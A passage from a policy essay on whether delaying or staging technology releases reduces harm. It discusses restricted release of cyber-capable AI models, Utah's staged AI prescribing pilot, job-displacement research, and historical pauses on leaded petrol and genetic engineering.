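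OpenAI also limited who could use GPT-5.5 without strict safeguards, so its release did not give ordinary criminals the same abilities. A better measure of the time gained is how long it took before anyone could download a comparable model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated this gap from test scores. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared two models directly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, which came out in June. Controls on the strongest closed models therefore gave defenders roughly five months before anyone could run a comparable model without its developer's safeguards.

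*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws in October that people in the industry called "Black October". Security teams were overstretched, which Lambert read as a sign that they were doing their job. The restriction had given them a start on repairs that will take much longer than nine weeks.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Holding a product back is not the only way to gain time. In October 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how oversight loosens in stages:

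| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. This is managed deployment, because the state knows who is using the product, a doctor looks for mistakes, and officials can end the pilot. Patients get some of the benefit right away, and most errors with an acne cream are easy to reverse.

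Even if doctors found no serious error in 500 patients, however, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 167. That may be acceptable for acne, but not for a drug that can stop the heart. The stages, as reported, also depend on how many patients the system has treated. A more cautious plan would let it move on only if its error rate was low enough, and would send it back a stage if the company changed the underlying model.

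### Lost jobs

Losing a job can have lasting effects even when the economy as a whole gains. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s. Five or more years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

Slower adoption should reduce such losses by letting more people retire or change jobs first. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and 4,000 leave by choice each year. Companies would have to dismiss about 80,000 people to eliminate the jobs over five years, but only about 20,000 to do it over 20 years. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue on related grounds that governments should slow automation somewhat, because displaced workers need time to find new work and often can't borrow enough to live on until they do.

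A technology that spreads slowly across a country may still arrive suddenly for the people affected. AT&T took decades to replace America's telephone operators with automatic switches, but it usually converted each city's exchange all at once. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that ten years after a city converted, women who had been operators there at the time were less likely to be working, and those who were tended to have worse-paid jobs. Younger women entering the labour market did about as well as before, because the number of other jobs had grown. Delaying the release of an AI model would only postpone losses like the operators' unless employers or governments used the time to retrain workers or let jobs disappear through retirement.

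### When delay prevented harm and when it moved it

The suspension of leaded petrol in 1925 and the pause in genetic engineering in 1974 both lasted a year or less, and neither settled whether the technology was dangerous. Their outcomes differed largely because genetic engineering resumed under restrictions that the NIH relaxed as evidence came in, while leaded petrol went back on general sale and research into its safety passed to people with an interest in selling it. The length of a pause may therefore matter less than whether controls remain until the research is done.

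Delaying Mythos Preview probably reduced the harm to Firefox users permanently, since an attacker with a better model in November would no longer find those 271 flaws. For people who depend on a program whose only maintainer had no time to read Anthropic's reports, the delay mostly moved the danger from spring to autumn, when a theft of their medical records would be just as permanent.

Delay can also cause lasting harm, as it did for patients who died waiting for an effective drug. If California had banned driverless cars until they were nearly perfect, human drivers would probably have injured some people whom Waymo's cars did not. California's staged permits made more sense than a ban because one faulty taxi can injure only a few people before the state takes it off the road. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back, so delay is useful only before release.
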